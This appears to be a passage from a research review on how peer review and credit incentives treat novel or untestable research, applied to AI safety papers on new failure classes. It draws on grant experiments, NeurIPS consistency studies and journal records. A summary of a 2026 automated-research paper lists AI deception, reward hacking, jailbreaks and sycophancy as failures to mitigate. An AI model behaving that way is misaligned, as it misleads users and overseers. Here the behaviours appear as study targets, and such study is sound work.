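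The waste in this model also has a limit. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student project, starts from a worst case in which identical researchers acting selfishly achieve half the value they could. Adding a fear of being scooped reduces the worst-case ratio of best to actual value from 2 to below 1.5.

The remedy requires the community to know which neglected problem deserves the extra credit, but people disagree about whether an untested failure class does. If the community over-rewarded every alarming proposal, it would attract many of them, including some "objective laundering".

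### When a finished paper resembles a proposal

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) examines how the timing of review changes what scientists study. It assumes that scientists value an experiment for changing beliefs. The experiment's expected value is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the value of the shift in belief it would cause, summed over all outcomes.

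The result depends on whose beliefs are used in each part of the sum. An author who plans to publish uses her own beliefs to predict the outcome and her colleagues' beliefs to judge how much it will surprise them. Proposal reviewers use their own beliefs to predict the outcome, because nobody has run the experiment yet.

Their example is a definitive test for life on Mars. Suppose 70% of the field is virtually certain there is none and the other 30% is virtually certain there is. Anyone the test proves wrong values the result at 1, and anyone it proves right values it at 0. An author who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70% of her colleagues, so the experiment is worth 0.7 to her. If she applies for a grant, reviewers who care only about their own learning value the experiment at 0, since each expects to be proved right. Reviewers who consider what their colleagues would learn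 value it at (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.42, on average.

Most experiments are less definitive. In the numerical part of the 2021 paper, the value of a shift in a reader's confidence is the square of the change in probability. A shift from 20% to 70% is worth 0.25, and one from 20% to 30% is worth 0.01. Authors therefore look for claims that they believe and their colleagues mostly doubt. They avoid claims the field considers settled, because colleagues would dismiss a contrary result as a fluke. Proposal reviewers don't let authors exploit such disagreements, so the reviewers favor questions that they themselves find uncertain.

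Conferences judge finished work, so this model predicts that they should be fairly open to surprising results, such as an experiment that reveals a new kind of AI failure. But an author with an untestable threat model has no result to show. Suppose she is 90% sure that chains of AI systems training their successors will stop catching certain errors, and her reviewer thinks it 10% likely. If she could run an experiment, she could expect the outcome to persuade the reviewer. Without one, the reviewer falls back on the 10% estimate, much as a grant panel would when judging a proposal. Her paper may do even worse than a proposal, which could at least lead to a result later.

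This is an inference, because the model covers experiments, not arguments. Arguments also change people's minds, and a proof can do so as thoroughly as data. But Gross and Bergstrom assume that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome would be if a given theory were true, and suggest this shared understanding might be what a paradigm is. Readers of an informal argument about future AI systems have no such agreement. The inference should therefore hold better for threat models stated in prose than for those an author can express as a theorem.

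Gross and Bergstrom also caution that their analysis works best for questions of roughly equal importance. An antiviral drug for COVID-19 with a small chance of success may be worth testing because so much depends on it. By the same reasoning, a paper that raises a reviewer's estimated probability of a catastrophic failure from 1% to 3% is useful, although the squared change is only 0.0004. A reviewer who took the stakes seriously could accept the paper without being convinced by it.

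### Failure that looks like idleness

In any field that rewards output, even perfectly fair reviewers may be unable to tell whether a researcher with nothing to show after two years tried something bold or did very little. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) studies this problem using a hidden-action model, in which one party pays another without being able to observe what the other does. The scientific community can see a researcher's publications but not the hours worked or the risks taken.

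To encourage hard work, the community has to give larger rewards to people who publish than to people who don't. This also penalises anyone whose risky project fails. The community could compensate with enormous rewards for major discoveries, but most researchers dislike risking their livelihoods. Because scientists largely set their own reward system, they settle on a flatter one and do safer work.

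In the numerical example, a project's risk r is the probability that a researcher working at full effort gets nothing publishable. A publishable result is worth r on average, so expected output at full effort is r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r is one half. Under the rewards researchers would choose for themselves, output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower, but the researchers are better off. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the community takes too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publication. A second example, in which effort also improves the quality of results, suggests the same, but they have no general proof for that case. They assume that all researchers are alike and that each attempts a single study.

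In this model, the problem arises because effort is hidden; hidden risk alone would not cause it. If the community could see how hard people worked, it could reward everyone who did the work and let them take risks. This fits the earlier expectation that students and academics should feel the pressure most, since a hiring committee sees a CV, while a manager at an AI company can see what an employee has been doing for six months.

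Publication incentives can matter even if researchers don't respond to them. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community in which labs that earn more credit spread their style of work. Cautious labs can take over if risky projects are hard to fund or publish, but larger payoffs for successful risky projects make risk-taking labs more likely to prevail. Much the same selection occurs in Wentworth's story, where Bob keeps his grant while Alice leaves the field.

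The best counterargument comes from later work by the same two researchers. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models a contest in which only the most valuable results win, as when young scientists compete for faculty jobs. A safe project usually succeeds, but it loses to riskier projects that succeed. In a large contest with prizes for a quarter of the entrants, everyone ends up choosing a project with only a 25% chance of success. If entry is optional, some people may play safe. When an elite journal has room for a quarter of the studies and gives twice the credit of a specialist journal, half the researchers choose projects with a 50% chance of success and the other half choose projects with no risk. If the elite journal gives four times the credit, everyone chooses a risky project.

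So scarce jobs could push AI safety researchers toward bold work. This requires hiring committees to rank candidates by their best result rather than their number of papers, and bold projects to succeed in ways those committees can recognise. Fierce competition might therefore produce daring experiments on deception or reward hacking while leaving untestable threats as neglected as before.

### A worked example

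This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the incentive could be. In two years, a researcher can write either four refinement papers or one paper proposing a new failure class. Each refinement paper has a 0.35 chance of acceptance and brings 1 unit of credit if accepted. The paper on the new class has a 0.10 chance of acceptance. The researcher submits each paper once, and acceptance decisions are independent.

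Expected credit from refinement is 4 × 0.35, or 1.4 units. To match it, the new paper would have to earn 1.4 ÷ 0.10, or 14 units, if accepted. A paper that founds a line of research can easily be worth more to its author than fourteen small improvements.

The refiner has an 82% chance (1 − 0.65⁴) of at least one acceptance, while the researcher who writes the new paper has a 10% chance. A student who needs a publication to get the next job will care more about this chance than about the average reward. In their 2024 example, Gross and Bergstrom represent such caution by making satisfaction rise with the square root of the reward. On that assumption, the new paper would need a reward of about 110 units to match refining.

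Other assumptions lower the break-even value. If the researcher can submit every paper up to three times at the same odds, the chance of eventual acceptance is 73% for each refinement paper and 27% for the new one, and the break-even value drops from 14 units to about 11. A position track might offer better odds than 0.10. A tenured professor can write three refinement papers and spend the remaining time on the strange idea, an option that a single-study model excludes. The result depends most on the gap between the acceptance probabilities of 0.35 and 0.10, and only evidence about real reviewers can show whether such a gap exists.

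### Doubling the refinements

If automation doubles the number of refinement papers to eight but does not make the new paper faster to write, expected credit from refinement rises to 2.8 units, and the new paper has to be worth 28 units to match it. The refiner's chance of at least one acceptance rises to 97%.

Conferences might not have room for all these papers. If submissions double and acceptance rates halve, the refiner is back to 1.4 expected units, from eight papers at 0.175 each. But the new paper's chance of acceptance has also halved, to 0.05, and its author works no faster than before, so the break-even value is still 28.

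There is already evidence that automation helps with one side of this choice. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, describes AI agents that looked for training methods to reduce ten failures specified in advance. These included jailbreaks, deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. All ten were already widely studied, and each had several benchmarks.

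Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a small model for about half an hour, then received a score and posted it for the others to build on. A run could last 48 hours, and the agents produced 1,601 methods. The best methods reduced every targeted failure and also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers.

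Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the winning automated method was the best of around 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

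The agents mostly stayed close to the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning methods became more original than the human ideas on both failures they tried. But the agents were still solving known problems and had no way to propose a failure beyond the existing ten. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimise.

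This makes the doubling in the example plausible but doesn't measure it, because a training method is not an accepted paper. Two other papers give reasons to expect an uneven effect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear measure of success, where an automated programme could make systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) warns that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever publication rewards, which affects the questions a community keeps supporting.

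The effect could also reverse. If anyone can buy a decent jailbreak defence for a few hundred dollars, reviewers may stop being impressed by one. If credit for each refinement paper fell to a quarter of a unit, eight of them would bring 0.7 units, and the new paper would need to be worth only 7 units. Automation may eventually help with new failures too. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a reliable test. Such a system would shorten the slow start considerably, but somebody would first have to observe the failure.

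### What the models leave out

All these models assume that researchers are motivated only by credit or something close to it. Kitcher recognised that stubbornness, loyalty and political commitment also keep people on unpopular projects, and he thought the community might benefit from this. Curiosity can also keep people on such projects. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) finds that scientists take more risks than they would if they only wanted to maximise citations, but still pass up most risky opportunities.

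Moral motivation may matter more in AI safety than in chemistry. Many people enter the field because they think AI could do enormous harm. Someone who believes that an untested failure could kill people has a reason to write about it even if they expect no credit, and can post the argument on a forum the same day. In the models, that post would count as a failure because it wasn't accepted for publication.

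Funders can also remove much of a researcher's fear of ending up with nothing, for example by offering a grant that provides two years of support whatever the outcome. In the 2024 model, such a guarantee weakens the incentive to work unless the funder can observe the work. A small funder in regular contact with its grantees might find this easier than a national agency with thousands of them. Gross and Bergstrom point out that many funders with programmes for risky research also ask applicants what their previous grants produced, which restores the penalty for failure at renewal.

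## Experiments on how reviewers treat unfamiliar work

The worked example used invented acceptance chances of 35% for a refinement paper and 10% for a paper on a new failure class. Complaints from rejected authors can't supply real figures, since a reviewer may have turned down a strange paper because it was bad. Experiments can provide better evidence by having many reviewers judge the same work, or by varying what each reviewer sees. Most of the experiments relevant to novelty come from medical grant review.

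### Novel proposals at a medical school

For *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with the administrators of a grant competition at a leading US medical school. The school received 150 short proposals for research on a disease of the endocrine (hormone) system. The twelve winners each got $2,500 and better odds in a second round worth $1 million. The administrators recruited 142 faculty members as evaluators and sent each 15 randomly chosen proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

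To measure novelty, a professional librarian tagged each proposal with standard index terms from PubMed, a database of about 22 million medical papers. A proposal's novelty was the share of its term pairs that had never appeared together in a PubMed paper. For example, a proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if 13 of them are new, its novelty is about 0.20. The proposals' scores ranged from 0 to 0.47.

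The 2012 analysis found that evaluators gave lower scores to more novel proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty (0.11 on this scale) lowered the score by 0.24 points, enough to drop a proposal about seven places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty. The penalty appeared even though the school had openly encouraged "out of the box" ideas.

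*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, draws on the same competition but describes a different curve. In the 2012 version, scores fell fairly steadily as novelty rose, whereas in the 2016 version they rise with novelty at first, and most of the penalty falls on the most novel fifth of proposals. The later curve is more plausible for conferences, because reviewers there expect something new. If AI safety reviewers behave the same way, they will reward a jailbreak defence for a fresh idea and mark down only papers that are much more novel.

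The size of the penalty is less certain than short summaries of this research suggest. The 2016 analysis ranks proposals by novelty and estimates that moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers the score by 2.67 points out of 10. That estimate adjusts for the author's publication record, the proposal's topic, and features such as its length and number of references. It uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores because some of this information existed only for authors at the host university. Without adjustments, the estimated penalty is 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which does not rule out a penalty of zero.

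Adjusting makes sense because, if stronger researchers submit the more novel proposals, the quality of their work will hide a novelty penalty in a raw comparison. Boudreau and colleagues also found that adding controls generally made the estimate more negative, whereas one would expect it to shrink if novel proposals were merely worse in ways the controls capture. But novelty is measured per proposal, and those 689 scores cover at most the 72 proposals that came from inside the university. The statistical model also adjusts for individual topic keywords, which is a lot to estimate from 72 proposals. These evaluators probably marked down the most novel work, but the 2.67-point estimate could easily be wrong.

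Researchers cannot randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. The 2016 paper therefore acknowledges that highly novel proposals may be worse bets on average. In that case, the lower scores would be accurate forecasts rather than a novelty penalty, which is a lower score for departing from existing research when quality is equal.

### Harsher scores from specialists

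The administrators did assign evaluators at random, so the experiment gives firmer evidence about how expertise affects scores. Evaluators who had published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points lower than those who hadn't. A finer measure compared each proposal's index terms with those of the evaluator's papers. By that measure, the evaluators closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those furthest from it.

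The most likely reason is that specialists notice more flaws. Boudreau and colleagues did not find that specialists were especially hard on proposals that were both novel and close to their field, which would be expected if they were protecting their own work from competitors. The choice of evaluator also had a large effect on how individual proposals ranked. If the school had ranked each proposal by its closest expert's score alone, the average proposal would have moved by almost 32 places.

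This effect could favor papers on new failure classes. A paper on jailbreak defences will usually go to reviewers who have published on jailbreaks and know the benchmarks' weak points. A failure class proposed last month has no specialists yet, so its reviewers will be relative outsiders, who were the more generous group at the medical school. The expertise effect was roughly as large as the novelty effect, so the two might partly cancel out. But outsiders may also be less able to tell a new failure class from a renamed old one, and a generous score based on that kind of misunderstanding is of little use to the field.

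### What reviewers do with each other's scores

The medical school's evaluators worked alone, whereas conference reviewers usually see one another's reviews and can change their scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on the effects of such exchanges, run inside real competitions for medical research awards with 369 evaluators, 97 proposals and 761 reviews. One competition asked for health problems that computing could help solve, and the other for research on the microbes that live in the human body.

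Evaluators scored a proposal, then saw a range of made-up scores that the experimenters presented as coming from other reviewers. They could then revise their own score. Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut their score by 0.76 points more than those who saw scores in line with their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points.

Part of that gap arises because evaluators who began near the top of the scale could see only lower scores. Evaluators who began in the middle, and could have seen either, lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap widened again, to 0.66 against 0.50, when Lane and colleagues compared evaluators who had started from the same score. The asymmetry is probably real, but its size depends on which evaluators are compared.

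In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. When evaluators had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments dealt with the proposal itself, often raising weaknesses they hadn't mentioned before. When they had seen higher scores, 74% did, and more evaluators just wrote that they trusted their first judgement. So sharing scores seems to make evaluators look for faults. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favors proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses.

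The main analysis doesn't compare novel proposals with conventional ones. The result matters for novelty only if novel work has faults that are easier to name, which is likely for a threat model without a test. A reviewer can write "There is no evaluation" without doing any research, but explaining the idea's value, if it has any, to a sceptical colleague takes much longer.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) found in *Choose Your Moments* that scientists were more welcoming of disagreement between reviewers. The researchers asked 313 biomedical scientists, all of whom had held NIH grants, to act as the official who decides what to fund. Each scientist ranked four projects at a time. The titles and summaries were real, but the researchers invented the 30 reviewer scores shown with each project so that they could vary the average and the spread independently. The NIH ranks proposals mainly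 by their average score.

The scientists also cared most about the average score. Raising it by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project. But when two projects had the same average, they leaned towards the one that reviewers disagreed about. Raising the variance by one standard deviation made them 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose a project. This preference was stronger when the project was close to the scientist's own research, which is some evidence that specialists are not merely harsh. If the NIH adopted the scientists' preferences, about 5% of its funding decisions would change, or 10% if it followed the preferences of the scientists nearest to each topic.

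Carson and colleagues also found that a very low score counted against a project about as much as a very high one counted for it. This differs from the asymmetry in the award competitions, possibly because the tasks were different. An evaluator who learns that others gave lower scores may worry about having missed something and may not want to look careless. The scientists in the choice experiment had no earlier judgement of their own to defend. Area chairs are in a similar position to those scientists, so a divisive paper may have a better chance with them than with its reviewers.

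That hope is modest because the scientists were making hypothetical choices, and only about 9% of those contacted across the whole project finished. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists picked four projects from ten and then heard that the budget had changed. They tended to drop the projects with the most disagreement when it shrank, but did not particularly favour adding such projects when it grew. If conference organisers react to competition for places in the same way, divisive papers will be at the greatest disadvantage in the years when submissions grow fastest.

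### Two committees, one set of papers

Machine learning also has large peer-review experiments, though they measure how consistent decisions are, not how reviewers treat novel work. In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent committees review about a tenth of its submissions. They disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%.

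In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had grown several times larger since 2014, but its decisions had not become noticeably less consistent.

When the organisers asked senior committee members about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline, 45% supported the member's own committee, and 7% supported the other committee. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), in which the 2014 chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence revisited their data, attributes the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments. Authors were no more consistent in a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, where coauthors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

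Duplicating a tenth of the submissions added about 10% to the committee's workload, so few conferences will do it often. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead estimates the noise from ICLR records from 2017 to 2025 and checks the method against both NeurIPS experiments. In one of its settings, simulated committees disagree about as often as the real ones did in 2021.

None of this shows bias against unfamiliar work. Noise in the scores can get an unfamiliar paper accepted as easily as rejected, and whether it hurts papers that divide reviewers depends on how a conference combines the scores. Suppose two papers each go to three reviewers. Every reviewer would give the first, a solid refinement paper, 6 out of 10. Half of all reviewers would give the second, a paper on a new failure class, 9, and the other half would give it 3, so both papers average 6 across all reviewers.

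If the required average is 6, the solid paper always gets in, and the divisive one gets in when at least two of its three reviewers like it, which happens half the time. If the required average is 7, the solid paper never gets in, and the divisive one still has a 50% chance. So a selective conference that only averages scores can favor divisive work. Requiring consensus, however, hurts divisive work. If a single 3 is enough to reject a paper, all three reviewers must like the divisive one, and its chance falls to one in eight.

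Reviewers discuss papers before a conference decides on them. If enthusiasts lower their scores more than sceptics raise theirs, as happened in the award competitions, each reviewer will have something closer to a veto, even though conferences don't formally grant one. The author can resubmit elsewhere, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. But with a one-in-eight chance each time, the divisive paper has only a 33% chance of being accepted within three attempts.

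This argument assumes that unfamiliar work divides reviewers, but Boudreau and colleagues didn't find this at the medical school. Evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores, and scores for the most novel fifth were no more spread out than scores for the rest. If machine learning reviewers are similar, a rule that rewards disagreement would do little to help papers on new failure classes. The 2021 NeurIPS analysis could not show whether they are, because it didn't sort papers by novelty.

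Two of its findings still matter to someone with an untestable threat model. The first is that highly selective decisions can be arbitrary. If NeurIPS had taken only the papers marked for special presentation, one committee would have picked 29 and the other 25, and only 3 papers would have been on both lists. The 2025 position track accepted about 8% of its submissions, so its choices may have been quite arbitrary too, and a rejection there is weak evidence about an argument's merit.

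Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a possible reform in which a conference would judge only technical correctness and ignore perceived importance, since importance is so subjective. A paper about AI systems training their successors would probably do worse under that rule, because its main attraction is its importance and reviewers can't check whether it is correct.

### Reviews written with language models

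All these experiments recruited people as reviewers, but conferences can no longer assume that their reviewers are people. *The Review Lottery* cites Weixin Liang and colleagues' 2024 case study of ChatGPT's impact on reviews at AI conferences, and language models have become far more capable since then.

A language model may or may not share the medical evaluators' habits. If it learned to write reviews from past ones, it may well request baselines and ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) whether or not they suit the paper. It could also give a paper more attention than a tired reviewer with four to read, and it may have learned enough of the older literature to recognize a known failure under a new name.

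The bigger change might be to the random errors in reviewing, because if many reviewers consult the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Two committees would then agree more often, so the conference would look more reliable by the measure NeurIPS used in 2014 and 2021. But an author who gets an unsympathetic human reviewer can hope for a more sympathetic one at the next conference. If a widely used model rates the paper poorly, the same objection will come up everywhere.

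Using language models as reviewers would at least make the effect of novelty easier to study. An experimenter can show a model the same paper hundreds of times and change only one feature, such as whether it describes the failure as new. This wouldn't work with human reviewers, who would remember the paper. The results would apply only to the models tested, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each new release.

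### From medical grants to AI safety papers

The worked example's invented drop in acceptance, from 35% to 10%, looks too large under one analysis of the medical school's competition and plausible under another. For a rough comparison, suppose a paper's score varies around its expected value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.44 points, the spread of the proposals' average scores in that competition. The expected score would then have to fall by about 1.3 points to produce the drop. By the 2012 estimate, the most novel proposal would lose only about one point relative to the least novel, so novelty alone couldn't account for it. By the 2016 estimate, moving halfway up the novelty ranking would be enough.

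A more basic problem with these figures is that counting new pairs of index terms measures how unusual a combination of topics is, not how hard a claim is to check. A jailbreak defence that borrowed its method from immunology would score high, although anyone could test it on a standard benchmark in an afternoon. The paper on chains of successor systems might score low, because "training", "evaluation" and "error" have appeared together in thousands of papers. The medical proposals, too, were ideas that researchers could investigate in the ordinary way. These experiments are therefore some evidence of how reviewers treat unfamiliar topics, but very little evidence of how they treat claims that nobody can check.

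An untestable claim could well fare worse than an unfamiliar one. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty in 2012, but they would be the main complaint against a threat model with no test, added to any dislike of novelty. The medical evaluators were judging plans, so they had no reason to expect results. A conference reviewer may count missing results as a defect even if the paper's argument is good.

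A conference could test whether reviewers reward a paper for including an experiment more than for what the experiment teaches them. The organisers would prepare two versions of a few dozen papers on unfamiliar threat models, one with a small experiment on a toy system and one with the argument alone, and send each version to randomly chosen reviewers. If the experiments added little evidence but raised scores a good deal, reviewers would be rewarding their presence more than their content. The organisers could run the same comparison on papers about jailbreaks to see whether reviewers demand more evidence for an unfamiliar threat than for one they already believe in.

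## Records of journals, grants and careers

In the experiments, reviewers judged work that had been chosen for them. Records from journals and funders cover far more work, and the decisions in them affected real careers. But they include only work that scientists chose to do and submit. If a journal publishes few unusual papers, its reviewers may be rejecting them, or authors may be sending them elsewhere or not writing them. Studies of these records have reached different conclusions about whether novel work is at a disadvantage, and few show which of these explanations apply.

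### Novel papers after publication

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) used reference lists to measure the novelty of 661,643 research articles from 2001. An article made a new combination if it cited two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. The combination added more to the article's novelty score if the two journals came from distant parts of science. About 89% of articles made no new combination. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its subject.

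One such article showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that suppresses gene activity. It cited both *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, a new combination of journals. The discovery led many other researchers to study the drug as a cancer treatment.

Wang and colleagues found that, over 15 years, highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their subject than comparable articles with no new combination. They were also more likely to be among the least cited 10%. But when citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be top-cited, and they moved ahead only in the fourth year. Most of their advantage came from citations in other fields. In their own field, they were less likely to be top-cited for the first seven years and never did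 significantly better than ordinary articles.

This delay could hurt a young researcher's job prospects. A student who publishes a highly novel paper in the second year of a doctorate may apply for jobs before it overtakes more ordinary ones, and the hiring committee will probably come from the field where the paper is slowest to gain recognition.

Highly novel articles also appeared in less prominent journals. The journals' impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was about 17% lower than for comparable articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that novel papers have trouble getting into leading journals. But they had data only on published articles, so they couldn't tell whether leading journals had rejected these papers or never received them.

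### What journals accept

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, also had records of rejected manuscripts. They analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences, using data from two publishers. They also measured novelty by pairs of cited journals, but by how unusual the pairs were rather than whether they were entirely new. A manuscript's most unusual pairs determined its novelty score and its median pair determined its conventionality score, so a manuscript could score high on both.

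The journals accepted 32% of these manuscripts. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. *Cell* was an exception and favored less conventional work. At most of these journals, the best strategy was to add a few surprising connections to a familiar body of research.

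The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. Overall, reviewers were about as likely to recommend a novel manuscript as an ordinary one, and they didn't disagree more about novel manuscripts. Editors sent novel manuscripts out for review more often. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors also accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the gap was 18 points. At a machine learning conference, the nearest equivalent to an editor is an area chair. If conference reviewers are also neutral about novelty, whether a paper on a new failure class is accepted may depend on whether its area chair wants something new.

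Teplitskiy and colleagues could therefore separate reviewers' behavior from editors', and to some extent from authors' choices, but they saw only what authors had sent to these journals. They also needed a published version of each manuscript to calculate its novelty, so they excluded rejected papers that were never published or that they couldn't trace. This removed about half of the rejected manuscripts at *Cell*. If the missing ones were unusually novel, the journals would look more open to novel work than they were. For 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts, the researchers had both the submitted and published versions, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. This check addresses changes made during revision, but not the missing papers.

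Novel papers may also take longer to get through review. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022), a summary of research by Liang, Mao and Li on about 700,000 publications, reports that journals took longer to handle novel papers. Authors could account for part of that delay, because handling time usually includes the time they spend on revisions.

The higher acceptance rate and the lower impact factor could both be real. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to the same journal, whereas Wang and colleagues compared articles across all journals. If researchers with novel papers tend to avoid leading journals, their work will appear in less prominent ones even if the leading journals would have accepted it. The two teams also set very different thresholds for novelty. Only 11% of Wang and colleagues' articles from 2001 made even one new combination,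 so the most novel fifth of manuscripts probably includes many that they wouldn't have called novel. Editors might therefore favor the most novel fifth as a group but still reject the most novel 1%.

### Rejected papers that became famous

Critics of peer review often cite famous rejections. *Nature*, for example, turned down Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the basic forces of physics, for being "too removed from reality". Such cases can't show how often journals make this mistake, because few people collect examples of strange papers that journals were right to reject.

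In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 of them, and 757 of the rejected ones later appeared elsewhere. The 62 attracted more citations on average than those 757. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, with editors rejecting 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

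The journals rejected all 14 of the biggest successes, but this is weak evidence that they were biased against such papers, because they rejected twelve papers for every one they accepted. If they had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have had about a one in three chance of missing all 14. The result does suggest that the journals were not especially good at spotting the biggest successes.

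Citations are also an imperfect way to check a journal's decisions. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* notes that authors disproportionately cite papers from prominent journals, and that reviewers' comments may improve a paper before another journal publishes it. The preference for prominent journals makes the success of the rejected papers more impressive, while any improvement from review makes it less so.

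Bloom (2014) defends the three journals in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, writing as executive editor of one of them, *The BMJ*. She argues that critics confuse the job of specialists, who assess whether a study is technically sound, with that of editors, who choose what will matter to their readers. *The BMJ*'s editors look for broad interest and possible effects on clinical practice, so they can reasonably reject an excellent laboratory study that other scientists go on to cite heavily.

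Siler and colleagues can thus separate editors' decisions from reviewers', and their most striking result is about editors. It doesn't establish that the 14 papers were unconventional. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, that was only one of several explanations they offered. Editors at *Cell* liked novelty more than their reviewers did, so we also can't assume that editors everywhere are cautious.

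### Risk and novelty in grant renewals

Grant panels judge plans, so they may be more conservative than journals. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, describe several studies that point this way. One compared NIH grant holders with similar scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives longer grants and doesn't demand early results. The Hughes scientists used more novel keywords and had more successes and more failures. But this comparison can't show whether Hughes chose bolder scientists or gave similar scientists more freedom.

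Another study compared papers by the age of the newest important idea in them. In 2010–2014, the NIH funded a larger share of papers using ideas of middling age than of papers using very new or very old ones. This pattern was absent in the 1990s. The study covered published papers rather than grant applications, so scientists with very new ideas may simply not have applied to the NIH.

A study of European Research Council grants included rejected applicants. The council exists to fund high-risk research, yet early-career applicants with a history of novel work were less likely than others to get a grant. The result was not robust for senior applicants. Because the study measured novelty in applicants' past papers rather than their proposals, it can't rule out that adventurous scientists submitted cautious proposals and lost for other reasons.

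In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) find "surprisingly little evidence" that it does, given how often scientists complain about it. The NIH doesn't normally release unfunded proposals, so they studied whether scientists who already had its standard research grant, the R01, got it renewed. Their data cover 103,164 grant periods from 1980 to 2015, and the NIH renewed about 45% of them.

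They used four measures of risk, all based on papers from the grant period that was ending. For each measure, the table gives the difference in renewal rates between the riskiest and safest tenths of grants, adjusted for characteristics of the scientist, institution and grant.

| Sign of risk | What counted as risky | Lower renewal rate for the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
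| Disruption | Later papers cited the work but ignored its references | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that were new to the scientist | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics absent from other funded proposals under the same panel that year | 4.0 points |

But novelty, which they measured separately, was associated with a higher renewal rate, and the benefit was about as large as the penalty for risk. Their measure of novelty resembled the one Boudreau and colleagues used at the medical school, except that a pair of index terms counted as new for three years after it first appeared in PubMed.

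Azoulay and Greenblatt use two medical discoveries to explain how novelty differs from risk. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but they could test the idea fairly directly. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused inflammation. Judah Folkman's research on how blood vessel growth contributes to cancer was much harder to build on, and few scientists were willing to engage with it for over a decade.

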